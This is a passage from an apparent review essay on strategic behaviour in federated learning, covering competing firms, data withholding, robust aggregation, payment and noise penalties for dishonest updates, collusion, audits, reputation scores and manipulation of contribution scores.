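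The model may also exaggerate the danger to a market leader, because customers in it respond to how much a bank has improved rather than how good it is. In the model, a bank whose fraud detection goes from terrible to mediocre attracts more customers than one whose detection was already excellent and improves slightly.

In *MarS-FL*, Wu and Yu conclude that every firm should contribute all its data, but they assume that contributing more improves a firm's own model, and their proof leaves its rivals' models unchanged. When everyone shares one model, a firm's contribution helps its rivals too, so the paper is better evidence on whether firms would join than on whether they would withhold data afterwards.

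### When the firm with more data joins

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, let the shared model help both sides. Two firms decide whether to train together, how much data to contribute and what price to charge, and consumers then choose between their products. Let s again measure how similar the products are, from 0 to 1. A firm's profit is proportional to the square of

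(2 − s²) · (its own quality) − s · (its rival's quality)

If both firms use the shared model, extra data improves both products equally. Raising the quality of both by one unit adds 2 − s² − s to this expression, which is positive unless the products are identical. Both firms therefore contribute all their data, even though this also improves the other firm's product.

It doesn't follow that both want to join. The firm with less data always gains, but the firm with more data joins only if

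(rival's gain in quality) / (own gain in quality) < (2 − s²) / s

The table shows the results of these formulas for one of the paper's numerical settings, where quality grows with the square root of the amount of data and the smaller firm has 10 units of data.

| Data of the larger firm | Joins without a subsidy if s is below | Joins with a subsidy if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
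| 50 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Without payment, a firm with ten times as much data as its rival will join federated training only if the two hardly compete. In a moderately competitive market, the smaller firm gains enough from the larger firm's participation to pay it to join. In a very competitive market, the larger firm loses more than the smaller one gains, so no payment can leave both better off.

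Meng and colleagues assume throughout that a firm that joins can't use the data it withholds, and their prediction that nobody withholds data depends on this. Insurer A could use its withheld data to correct the average after receiving it. If a firm can combine the shared model with its withheld data, contributing more improves only its rival's product, so its best choice is to contribute as little as the rules allow. Real firms probably fall between these two cases, since further training on withheld data can recover part of its value.

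Other market models predict collaboration under similar conditions. Tsoy and Konstantinov also find that two firms are more likely to share data when they compete less and when the learning task is harder. Colin-Mourre and colleagues find larger gains when the task is harder and when the firms start with similar amounts of data. They also propose a contract that keeps relative market shares constant. The largest firm receives everyone's data, and each other firm receives just enough to improve its precision by the same factor. If the largest firm's precision rises from 0.80 to 0.88, a firm at 0.60 gets enough data to reach 0.66. Under their assumptions, no firm gains by declaring less data than it has. However, a trusted party has to hold copies of the raw data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

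Firms can also choose partners that they don't compete with. In *FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), each client tells the server who its competitors are, and the server decides whose updates go into whose model. If hospital A competes with hospital C, A's updates don't go to C or to any hospital whose updates go to C. In a test with ten American hospitals, the models' average score for predicting deaths was 63.5 when each hospital trained alone and 82.3 with this method, where 50 is no better than guessing. The evidence is limited, because the experiment assumed which hospitals were rivals, and five of the hospitals had only about 100 patients each. The method also doesn't help a group in which everyone competes with everyone else.

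### Honest firms that robust rules drive away

Even a firm without rivals may leave if the shared model fits its data poorly, and a robust rule can make this more likely. Suppose five hospitals jointly estimate an average recovery time in weeks. The true values for four of them are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the value for a children's hospital is 3.0. If all five report accurately, the average of their values is 1.4 and the median is 1.0. The children's hospital then has a squared error of 2.56 with the average and 4.00 with the median. If it could use its own few patients to make an estimate with an expected squared error of 3, it would do better to stay if the shared model uses the average, but to leave if it uses the median.

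*LEAN* (2026), which proposes a method for training with poorly connected clients, calls this brittleness to legitimate differences in data a critical weakness of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. It avoids the problem by assuming that all clients are honest.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* measured the effect in its small groups of hospitals. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping all gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data this was the smallest hospital, which had 6 per cent of the patients. In the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to lose influence, so the group made less use of its richest sources of data.

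Weighting hospitals by size creates a different problem, because one centre holds 53.4 per cent of the skin images and a weighted median therefore returns that centre's update.

Losing a large member can hurt performance more than being attacked by it. The study compared training runs in which the largest hospital was Byzantine with runs in which it was absent. For rules that count each hospital once, its absence lowered performance by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points on the heart data and by 7.5 to 10.4 on the skin images. Its attacks changed performance by at most a further 2.6 points on the heart data and 3.8 on the skin images. A departure can also leave too few clients for the defence to work. Krum needs five clients to tolerate one attacker, so a group of five hospitals loses that protection if one leaves.

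### How departures spread

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates clients that can leave, unlike the hospitals in the previous study. In each round, a client compares the shared model with its own on data it has set aside. If the shared model is no better, the client keeps its own model and sends no update.

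With plain averaging and uneven data, participation collapsed. The first shared model was worse than many clients' own models, so those clients rejected it. The server then received fewer updates, the next model was worse, and more clients dropped out. On CIFAR-10, the average participation rate was 11 per cent and the shared model's accuracy was 17 per cent.

Yashwanth and colleagues propose FedUCA, in which clients tell the server how useful the shared model would be to them if their updates had more or less weight, and the minimum they would accept. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible. This raised participation to 53 per cent and accuracy to 67 per cent. But FedUCA relies on truthful reports and does not address Byzantine clients. A client could presumably also steer the model by exaggerating its minimum to obtain more weight.

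Part of the collapse came from clients' impatience. When Yashwanth and colleagues forced every client to take part in the first five rounds of plain averaging, accuracy rose from 17 to 48 per cent. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) likewise found that clients can do worse for hundreds of rounds than they would on their own. They prove that contributions very probably fall to zero if clients tolerate only a cumulative loss that is small compared with the initial deficit. They therefore include a grace period before promising each client that it will be better off.

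The evidence that robust rules drive honest firms away is indirect. In one study, robust rules gave unusual hospitals less weight. In another, by Yashwanth and colleagues, dissatisfied clients left, but that study did not use robust rules. The link is plausible because giving an unusual client less influence usually makes the shared model less useful to it.

### Rivals that train together

Some competing banks have nevertheless started to experiment with working together. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced results in September 2025 from a year of tests with 13 international banks, including ANZ, BNY Mellon and Intesa Sanpaolo. In one test, the banks checked each other's information on suspicious accounts, and in another they used federated learning to train a fraud-detection model. According to Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data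 sharing*, the tests doubled the rate at which the banks detected fraud in real time. A BNY executive quoted by Swift praised it for "bringing competitive organizations together behind a greater good".

Fraud detection may be a relatively easy case. Few customers choose a bank for its fraud model, so in the market models' terms the banks compete only weakly on this product. A neutral cooperative also ran the project, so no bank had to trust a rival with the server.

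However, the tests show little about whether the banks would share honestly. Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025) reports that the ten million transactions were synthetic. A bank gives away no advantage by contributing synthetic transactions, so it has no reason to withhold them. Training on their own customers' payments will be a harder test of the banks' willingness to share.

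Tan and colleagues list drug discovery among the promising uses of federated learning, but there too the partners would often be direct competitors. Drug companies would have a stronger reason to withhold molecular data than banks have to withhold fraud data, because a rival could use a better model to reach a valuable drug first.

The evidence of strategic behaviour in the studies discussed above comes from theory and simulated clients. None of them documents a firm manipulating a real consortium. A shortage of known cases would be weak evidence that such manipulation is rare, because a firm that withholds data looks like a firm with a small dataset, and its partners may never discover the difference.

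Contracts can limit withholding to some extent. The contracts that Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described could also require a minimum number of records, for example. An auditor inside each firm could count the records and look for duplicates without sending any data to the other firms. But the auditor would find it much harder to tell whether the firm had held back its most informative records.

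## Payments that make honest updates worthwhile

Under plain averaging, noise costs a competitor nothing, and FairRFL leaves a steering client no worse off when the server catches it. Putting a price on false updates could change both calculations, but the server has to set the price without knowing which updates are false. Dorner and colleagues use distance from the average for this. Each client i pays

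C · ‖m_i − m̄‖²

where m̄ is the average of all the updates and C, the penalty weight, is a number fixed in advance. The server then divides each client's payment equally among the other N − 1 clients.

In the earlier example with ten insurers, insurer A's true update was 100.4 and the honest average was 100.0. If A is honest, it pays 0.4²·C, or 0.16C. If it adds 5, it sends 105.4 and the average becomes 100.5, so it pays 4.9²·C, or about 24C.

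### The price at which noise stops paying

Suppose A adds noise of level a while its nine rivals are honest. The noise moves the average by a tenth of its size, so it shifts A's update relative to the average by the other nine tenths. A's payment therefore rises by 0.81·C·a² in expectation. Each rival's expected squared distance also rises, by 0.01·a², because the average has moved. A receives a ninth of each rival's payment, so it gets back an extra 0.01·C·a² in total. The noise therefore costs A a net 0.80·C·a².

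The noise raises the rivals' squared error by at most 0.01·a², which is what A gains. Honesty is therefore better whenever 0.80·C exceeds 0.01, or C exceeds 0.0125. For N clients, the condition is

C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

This gives 0.33 for three clients, 0.067 for five and 0.0001 for a hundred. With two clients, no value of C works, because both are equally far from their average and their payments cancel.

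Gain and cost both grow with a², so the same C deters noise of level 5 and noise of level 500, which a fixed fine could not do. The threshold also doesn't depend on λ, the weight a firm gives to its own accuracy, because the noise doesn't change that accuracy.

The comparison assumes that firms value money and model quality on the same scale. Suppose every insurer would pay €1 million to raise its rivals' average squared error by one unit, and C is 0.02, or €20,000 per unit of squared distance. Noise of level 5 is then worth €250,000 to A and costs it €400,000. But if insurer B values its rivals' errors twice as highly, the same noise is worth €500,000 to B, so B will add it. The server has to set C for the firm that gains most from its rivals' errors, and that firm has a reason to hide how much it gains.

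### Why the clients share the proceeds

If the server kept the money, the threshold for C would be slightly lower, at 1/(N − 1)². But each honest insurer would pay 0.9·C on average (€18,000 at the prices above), since even honest updates differ from their average. When the clients share the proceeds, each honest insurer on average receives as much as it pays. The server also makes no profit, so it has no financial interest in noisy updates.

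An insurer must still prefer joining to working alone. If the other nine take part honestly, joining reduces its own squared error from 1 to 0.1, which raises its payoff by 0.9·λ. It also reduces the others' error from 0.111 to 0.100, which lowers the insurer's payoff by 0.011 because they are its competitors. Joining is therefore worthwhile if λ is above about 0.012. Dorner and colleagues state a stricter condition, λ > N/(N − 1)², or 0.12 for ten firms, because their proof drops a small term.

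Each firm with λ between 0.012 and 1 would join if the others did, even though all of these firms would get a higher reward if nobody had a good model.

### Peer prediction

Dorner and colleagues took the idea for their penalty from peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 as a way to get honest ratings when nobody can check them. A website pays each reviewer according to how well their rating helps predict other people's ratings. A diner who liked a restaurant has some reason to think others liked it too, so an honest rating is a good prediction. Similarly, an insurer's true average is evidence about the other insurers' averages.

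Rewarding agreement can also lead participants to agree on something other than the truth. Dorner and colleagues cite a proof that peer prediction elicits common knowledge rather than truth, and an experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed.

The insurers could have the same problem. Suppose they all know that last year's average claim was 100. If all ten send 100, they avoid any payment but learn nothing. An insurer that sent its real average would pay for the difference, so it has no reason to go first. Even if the others are honest, an insurer whose claims average 103 can expect to pay less by sending 101.

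The theorem excludes such strategies by banning guesses, as in the game without payments. The ban was mostly a technicality in that game, but it matters more here because the payments reward a good guess.

The theorem also shows that if C is above the threshold, adding no noise is best whatever the other clients do, but not shifting an update is best only if the others don't shift theirs. If nine insurers all raised their updates by 5, the honest tenth would be the outlier and pay the other nine an extra 20·C in total. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria exist. They expect firms to find honesty easier to coordinate on, and they prove that honesty gives the highest total reward of any equilibrium if every λ is at least 1.

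### What colluders can do

Several insurers can agree to shift their updates by the same secret amount s, in a direction chosen by coin toss. This pulls the average towards their updates, which reduces each one's payment. Each of them can also subtract the whole shift from the result, which the other insurers can't do.

The table applies the payment rule to such a group among ten insurers, assuming that the others are honest and trust the average.

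| Colluding insurers | Net payment by each colluder | C needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80·C·s² | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.53·C·s² | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.31·C·s² | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.13·C·s² | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | No value is enough |
| 6 | −0.09·C·s² | No value is enough |

With six colluders, the four honest insurers pay the dishonest ones. Dorner and colleagues prove nothing about collusion, but they expect the payments to work against small coalitions and fail against large ones. In this example, deterring even two colluders requires a penalty weight more than five times as high as deterring a single saboteur.

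Setting C at 0.80 to deter four colluders would expose honest firms to large financial risk. If sampling errors are normally distributed, an honest insurer's net payment averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 1.33·C. At C = 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.027, which is small compared with the benefit of taking part. At C = 0.80, it is 1.07, while an insurer with λ = 1 gains only about 0.9 from the collaboration.

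### Honest firms with unusual data

The server can't determine whether an update is far from the average because of sabotage or because of the client's data. An honest insurer whose customers' true average claim differs from everyone else's by δ pays an extra 0.80·C·δ², the same amount a saboteur pays for noise of level δ. At C = 0.02 and δ = 3, this is 0.144, or €144,000 at the earlier exchange rate.

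Honest firms with little data also pay more. The payments deter an insurer with 100 claims from computing its update on only 25, because the missing data have the same effect as added noise. But an insurer that really has only 25 claims pays the same extra 2.4·C.

In the model of Dorner and colleagues, these differences average out because every client draws its data at random and cannot predict whether it will be an outlier. A children's hospital among geriatric clinics, however, knows in advance that it will be one. Dorner and colleagues warn that such clients may not take part, even though the trained model needs their data to work well for groups that are otherwise underrepresented. They also consider it unfair to charge some honest participants large sums for bad luck. They therefore recommend keeping C as low as possible and using the payments only among firms, not individuals.

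### Many rounds of training

When training takes many rounds, the server charges clients for distance in each round. Dorner and colleagues prove that these charges limit how much noise a rational client will add.

The proof compares two training runs that differ only in one client's noise. Because the loss is strongly convex, later steps pull the two models back towards each other, so noise of level a in a given round can raise the client's final reward by at most g·a for some number g. The noise costs the client C·a²·(N − 2)/N in payments, which is the familiar 0.80·C·a² for ten clients. For large a, the cost always exceeds the gain, so a rational client never adds more noise than

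a = g·N / (C·(N − 2)), with g = 8·S·R / (h·√(T + q))

Here S is the steepest slope of the loss, h is its smallest curvature, and T is the number of rounds. R is an upper bound on how much the client's reward changes when the final models' losses change by a total of one, and q is a constant from the step-size schedule.

Doubling C halves the limit on noise. The server can make the limit as small as it likes but can't reduce it to zero, because a little noise may still earn more than it costs. The limit holds whatever the other clients do, provided there are more than two in total.

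If the limit on noise is ε, the model's expected loss after T rounds exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

(1 + M + ε²)/(N·T) + 1/T²

where M reflects the sampling noise in honest gradients. With honest clients the expression is the same without ε². The leading term shrinks as more clients join, whereas adding clients does not remove the Byzantine error floor. The improvement comes from assuming that every client responds to money, which a Byzantine client need not do.

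The theorem has several conditions besides strong convexity. Clients choose their noise levels before training, so they can't save their noise for the round where it would do the most damage. They compute each gradient from fresh samples, and their honest gradients are equally noisy. They also can't push the model in a fixed direction. Dorner and colleagues argue that a server could cancel a push it expected, but they leave directional attacks out of the theorem because the damage depends on where the model is when the push occurs.

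### Tests on neural networks

Neural networks don't satisfy these conditions, so Dorner and colleagues tested the payments in two simulations. One was the handwriting test described earlier, and the other used the same set-up to train a model to tell positive tweets from negative ones. In both, a third of the clients added noise, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| | Handwriting | Tweets |
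|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in final loss from noise | 0.042 at level 9 | 0.079 at level 5 |
| Penalty weight C | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Payment that 90% of honest clients stayed below | 0.006 | 0.034 |

In both tests, a large enough weight C made adding almost no noise the best choice. In the handwriting test, a weight of 0.00005 was enough to make noise of level 9 unprofitable. At four times that weight, 90 per cent of honest writers paid less than a seventh of the damage this noise would have done. The margin was narrower for the tweets, where the corresponding payment was over two fifths of the damage from noise of level 5.

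The payments also worked when the server used the coordinate-wise median and measured distance from the median instead of the average. With a large enough C, adding more noise reduced the noisy writers' reward instead of raising it. A federation can therefore combine the payments with the median, which limits the damage from clients that ignore the payments.

When one group of clients added a little noise and the other was honest, the honest group's reward rose slightly with C. This suggests that the noisy clients were compensating the honest ones, who could thus recover some of what they lost to sabotage.

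The tests made writers harder to deter in one respect. About 1,200 writers, a third of the total, changed their noise together, so each benefited from the damage they all did but paid only for its own updates. A writer acting alone would do far less damage for about the same price, so a lower C would probably have deterred it. However, the tests covered only random noise, which the writers did not adapt during training.

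The two tasks also show that C is hard to choose. Tweets needed larger weights than handwriting, and Dorner and colleagues say that theory offers no strong candidate for C when the loss isn't convex. Even for convex losses, the server would need to know the slope and curvature, which it may not. A group of banks could run a pilot to find a suitable C, but banks that wanted a low C would have a reason to behave well during the pilot.

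### Charging for exaggeration

A client that steers the model exaggerates its update, so *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* proposes charging for length instead of distance. In each round, client i pays

C · (‖m_i‖² − the average of ‖m_j‖² over the other clients)

If the result is negative, the client receives money. The payments add up to zero. Unlike the distance rule, this rule doesn't charge a client for an update of typical length that points in an unusual direction.

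Honest updates can also differ in length. In the earlier example with four clients and one parameter, training stops at 1.25 if all are honest and at 0.94 if client 1 triples its gradient. The payment rule gives the following results at those two points.

| Client | Gradient sent, all honest | Payment per round | Gradient sent, client 1 triples | Payment per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −1.3·C | 5.6 | 17.8·C |
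| 2 | 0.5 | −9.3·C | −0.1 | −24.3·C |
| 3 | −4.5 | 17.3·C | −6.4 | 29.8·C |
| 4 | 1.5 | −6.7·C | 0.9 | −23.3·C |

Tripling its gradient costs client 1 about 19·C per round and reduces its loss by 0.68. But client 3 pays the most in both cases, although it is honest and the manipulation hurts it. Payments large enough to deter the tripling would cost client 3 at least 0.62 in total over the rounds after the model has settled, even if everyone were honest. Payments that also deter slight exaggeration would cost it about twice as much.

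Charging for an update's distance from the average, instead of its length, would not help client 3. Where honest training stops, the average gradient is zero, so the distance equals the length and the client pays the same under both rules.

### Approximate honesty

The theorem for the length rule gives two approximate guarantees if the other clients are honest. A client's best update differs from its true one by at most about ε, and the total it can gain by lying is at most proportional to ε/N. The theorem allows clients to exaggerate and add noise, choosing both at random or in response to what has happened so far. They may also change the direction of an update if it still points far enough along the true gradient. This is a wider range of strategies than the multi-round theorem of Dorner and colleagues allows. The losses must again be smooth and strongly convex.

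If clients are approximately honest, the gap between the model's loss and the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as in ordinary training. The bound on what a client might pay grows as clients' gradients differ more in length and noise.

However, the recommended penalty weights are impractical for long training. The formula multiplies a round's weight by a factor for every later round. With small steps, each factor is about 1.4, so 100 later rounds make the weight about 10¹⁵ times larger. The proof requires such large weights because it allows the effect of an early lie to keep growing, although that effect usually doesn't keep growing when the loss is strongly convex. Constant weights avoid this problem but lose the theorem's guarantee.

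The experiments in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* used constant weights. Three large clients trained models to recognise handwriting, classify tweets and predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. One client multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor of up to three, and the other two were honest. Without payments, exaggeration clearly helped that client on the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks but barely helped on the tweets. With large enough payments, its reward fell as it exaggerated more.

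The handwriting results were similar when the server used the coordinate-wise median or FedAvg, although exaggeration had less effect to begin with under the median. The largest weight C tested was 0.00001 for the tweets and 0.0005 for handwriting with FedAvg, so the useful range of C varied considerably even among these small experiments.

### Being paid for sending too little

The theorem for the length rule assumes that clients never shrink their updates. If they could, the rule would reward free-riding, since a client that sends zeros receives money unless the others send zeros too. A client that is satisfied with the model would gain twice from sending a smaller update, because it would receive money and the model would change less.

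The distance rule has a similar weakness. A free-rider can return the previous round's average, which is less noisy than an honest update. With ten clients, a nearly unchanged gradient and a noise variance of one in each honest update, the free-rider receives about 0.72·C per round from the honest clients. Payments for accuracy therefore need a separate check that clients have done the work.

### Payments without a server

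In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) designed payments for clients that train without a server. In every round, each client takes a weighted average of its model and its neighbours' models, adds a step based on its own gradient, and sends the new model to its neighbours.

Each pair of neighbours then compares how abruptly their models' movements have changed. If a client's last three models are x₀, x₁ and x₂, the measure is

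‖x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀‖²

A parameter that moves from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2 adds nothing to this measure, and one that moves from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.5 adds 0.09. The client with the larger total pays its neighbour C times the difference between their totals. Both clients have seen all the models involved, so they can check the amount, and no third party has to collect the money.

Chen and Wang chose this measure because ordinary progress largely cancels out, which makes sudden manipulation easier to see. Steady exaggeration would partly cancel too, but the sampling noise it magnifies would not.

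Their guarantees are stronger than the earlier ones for long training. If its neighbours are honest, a rational client's manipulation shrinks to zero over time, and its total gain stays finite even if training never ends. The models converge to the exact optimum, and the losses need only be convex. These guarantees require the penalty weight to grow slightly faster than the number of rounds. Honest clients' payments still shrink to zero, because their models change less and less.

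Chen and Wang tested the method with five clients in a ring, two of which exaggerated their gradients or added noise. Without payments, both kinds of manipulation raised the two clients' rewards on the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks. With large enough payments, honesty was the two clients' best strategy, and the models regained most of the accuracy they had lost. But when the two clients could choose their best manipulation, Chen and Wang used a weight that rose much more slowly than the theorem requires, so this test doesn't directly confirm the theorem.

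The method does not solve the problem of small updates. Chen and Wang argue that a rational client won't free-ride, because a zero gradient doesn't reliably earn money and makes the client's own model worse. They concede that a malicious client may be able to collect payments by consistently using very small gradients. They add that stricter honesty requires larger payments, which may make some clients unwilling to take part.

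## Penalties without money, and monitoring

Payments work only if every firm values money and accuracy on the same scale, and public hospitals may be unwilling to fine one another. For such groups, Dorner and colleagues designed a second mechanism, in which a client that sends a suspicious update receives a less accurate answer.

### A noisier answer for outliers

The server averages the updates as usual but sends each client a different vector. Client i receives

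m̄ + √C · ‖m_i − m̄‖ · ε_i

where ε_i is random noise with a mean of zero and an average squared length of one, drawn separately for each client. The noise in the answer has an average squared length of C·‖m_i − m̄‖², the same expression as the payment. The client can still subtract its own distortion, but it can't subtract the server's noise because it never sees ε_i.

In the example with ten insurers, A's true update lies 0.4 from the honest average. With C = 0.025, the noise in A's answer has a standard deviation of about 0.06 if A is honest. If A adds 5, its update lies 4.9 from the new average, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.8.

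How much this hurts A depends on β, the weight it gives to its own data. Noise of level a raises A's squared error by 0.81·C·(1 − β)²·a², which A values at λ times that amount. If the nine rivals are honest and use the answer as well as they can, their error rises by 0.01·a²/(1 + C). A therefore does better without noise if

81·λ·C·(1 + C)·(1 − β)² > 1

### The missing assumption

Earlier versions of the paper claimed that honesty was a Nash equilibrium with no restriction on β. But the left side of the inequality is zero when β = 1. Making the server's answer worse doesn't punish a client that ignores it. Such a client can add any amount of noise while its own error stays at 1, the same as if it worked alone.

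Suppose C = 0.025 and λ = 1. If everyone is honest, each insurer has an error of 0.12. If A relies only on its own data, its error rises by 0.88, but noise of level 10 raises its rivals' error by 0.98, so A is better off. Noise of level 100 raises their error by 98 without harming A any further.

Dorner and colleagues discovered the gap when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The current version of the theorem requires β to be less than

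1 − 1/√(C·λ·(N − 1)²·(1 + C))

The theorem about payments needs no such limit, because a client owes the money whether or not it uses the answer.

### What the repair costs

By raising C, the server can bring the limit on β arbitrarily close to 1. Dorner and colleagues suggest that firms may also have their own limit, for example because they are committed to improving their estimate at least a little. A larger C also hurts honest firms, since their updates differ from the average too. In units where the error of a firm working alone is 1, an honest firm's error is (C + 1/N)/(1 + C).

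Dorner and colleagues give no numerical example, so the table below applies their formulas to ten firms with λ = 1.

| C | Honesty is best if β must stay below | Error of each honest firm | Share of the benefit of collaboration that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | No limit works | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 50% |

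Setting C = 0.025 does little harm to honest firms, but it deters only firms that would never give their own data more than 31 per cent of the weight, and a saboteur has a strong incentive to exceed that share. Setting C = 1 deters almost any firm that still uses the answer, but it removes half the benefit of collaborating. If ten firms all sabotaged one another with noise of level 3, their error would be 0.53, so a group that could keep noise below that level by other means would be better off without the penalty.

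The repair adds less error in large groups. A hundred firms with λ = 1 can cover weights up to 0.92 with C at about 0.016, which raises their error from 0.010 to 0.025. It also adds less error when firms care more about their own accuracy. With λ = 5, ten firms need C = 0.3 instead of 1. But the server has to set C for the firm with the lowest λ, and it may not know which firm that is.

Rejecting extreme updates could close the gap more easily. In the ten-firm example with C = 0.025, a distortion benefits the saboteur only if it is more than about 6.7 times the typical sampling error, whatever β the saboteur chooses. If the other nine firms are honest, the server can easily spot an update that far out. Rejecting such updates would make honesty an equilibrium again without any assumption about β.

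Insurer A can still escape the penalty if insurer B is honest and passes its nearly clean answer to A. The penalty also falls on an honest insurer whose customers' true average differs from everyone else's. If the difference is 3, the insurer gets extra noise with a variance of 0.18 at C = 0.025 and 7.3 at C = 1, which makes the answer almost useless to it. The theorem also covers only one round of estimating an average. In longer training, the server would have to send clients different models, so they would compute their gradients at different points.

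### Audits

Both mechanisms assess a client using only its update. An auditor with access to a firm's records could recompute the update and compare it with the one the firm sent, exposing any added noise or exaggeration. But audits are expensive and intrusive, so a federation can afford only a few, and the punishment has to be large enough to make up for the cases that nobody checks. If adding noise is worth €250,000 to a bank and an auditor checks one round in ten, the fine has to exceed €2.5 million, or €5 million if the auditor recognises only half of the false updates.

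*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) proposes a framework for deciding whom to audit and how severely to punish. It distinguishes the score that determines clients' rewards from welfare, meaning how well the model works where people use it. A hospital might improve the model's score on a public test while making the model worse for patients the test doesn't cover.

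The manipulability index is the largest gain in score a client can get per unit of welfare lost, if it alone changes its behaviour. If a hospital can gain four points on the test by lowering accuracy for patients by one point, the index is at least 4. A second index, the price of gaming, measures how much welfare falls when a given share of clients behaves this way.

The framework also sets two thresholds for sanctions. Below the lower one, clients still benefit from harmful gaming. Above the upper one, sanctions also discourage useful cooperation, such as two clients sharing data. Excessive sanctions can drive clients away, and one departure may trigger others.

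Kim and colleagues give an algorithm for allocating a fixed audit budget that is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best allocation would. They also recommend combining public tests with private ones and switching to another aggregation rule when warning signs appear. They report that their simulations, including one that trained a model on pictures of clothing, matched the framework's predictions.

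The 63 per cent guarantee is relative to the best use of the same budget, so it offers little assurance when the budget is too small. The indices also cover only the misbehaviour that the designer considers feasible, and a client may think of another kind. A more basic gap for competitors is that the framework defines a client's payoff as its rewards minus its costs, including sanctions, and leaves out any benefit from a rival's bad model. A bank that wants to harm its rivals may therefore spoil the model even if its own score doesn't improve.

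### Reputation scores

A server can also monitor clients continuously without inspecting their data. *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a score based on whether its updates point in the same direction as the overall gradient, how consistently it behaves and whether it responds on time. Clients with higher scores get more influence and larger rewards. Cai and colleagues report that the method improves accuracy even when 60 per cent of clients behave strategically.

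The paper also describes a way to exploit reputation systems, called cold-start deception, in which a client behaves honestly at first and reduces its effort once it has a good reputation. The paper's score tracks behaviour over time to counter this, but it deters a client less near the end of training, when few future rewards are left to lose. That is also when sabotage is most attractive to a competitor, because the competitor can remove its own noise exactly in the last round. A free-rider that returns the previous round's aggregate might also score well for direction, while an honest client with unusual data might not.

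### Rewards for contribution

A server can reward clients according to how much they improve the model, instead of punishing bad updates. The standard measure is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the improvement a client brings when it joins, averaged over every order in which the clients could join. Computing it exactly requires evaluating every possible group of clients, and twenty clients can form more than a million groups, so servers use approximations.

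Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested how contribution scores depend on the aggregation rule. One score estimates a client's Shapley value by measuring the loss of different combinations of the round's updates on the server's validation data. Another, here called the direction score, measures how closely the direction of a client's update matches that of the aggregate.

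In one experiment, five clients trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs. The first client had correct labels, and the others had increasing shares of their labels reassigned at random. The table shows their average scores over ten runs. Each row adds up to about 1, so equal clients would get 0.2 each.

| Labels reassigned | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction score, average | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
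| Direction score, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Shapley estimate, average | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Shapley estimate, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

With plain averaging, the direction score ranked the clients correctly. With Krum, the two clients with the worst labels got the highest scores, so a server that paid by this score would have rewarded them most. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum chooses badly when nearly all clients have noisy labels. They had also set Krum to tolerate two Byzantine clients among five, although its guarantee requires at least seven clients to tolerate two. The Shapley estimates show no clear pattern, and the differences between clients are mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

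The two scores also measured contribution differently. When one client held 51 per cent of the data and the server used plain averaging, that client's direction score was 0.556 and its Shapley estimate was 0.187. If money depends on the score, the largest firm and the smaller ones will prefer different scores, and a firm can benefit from the choice without sending a false update.

A client can also manipulate its score directly. In an experiment by Pejo and colleagues on ADULT, a dataset of personal records, one of five clients chose its update to maximise its own score. When all the clients had similar data, its Shapley estimate changed by an average of 103 per cent in the third round. Its score on a simpler measure, which compares the full group with the group without that client, changed by 214 per cent. The percentages are large partly because the original scores were close to zero.

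This attack also reduced the shared model's loss, and Pejo and colleagues ask whether it should count as an attack. The client earned its higher score by the agreed measure, but it did so by fitting its update to the server's validation data, and the improvement may not carry over to new data. Keeping the validation set secret, like the private tests that Kim and colleagues recommend, should make the attack much harder, because it needed the full set.

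In a second attack, a client tried to lower a particular rival's score. This required only 1 to 3 per cent of the validation data and worked best when clients' data differed, because the attacker could then harm one client without affecting the rest. But the attacker's own score always fell by more than its target's. With the Shapley estimate, the scores of untargeted clients often rose, so an accomplice might recover some of what the attacker lost. Repeating the attack over many rounds increased the model's loss so much that a server would notice.

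Both attacks assume that the client sees everyone else's updates before sending its own, which might be possible if the client hosts the server or intercepts the messages. Pejo and colleagues tested the attacks only with plain averaging, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work against a robust rule.

### Markets for gradients

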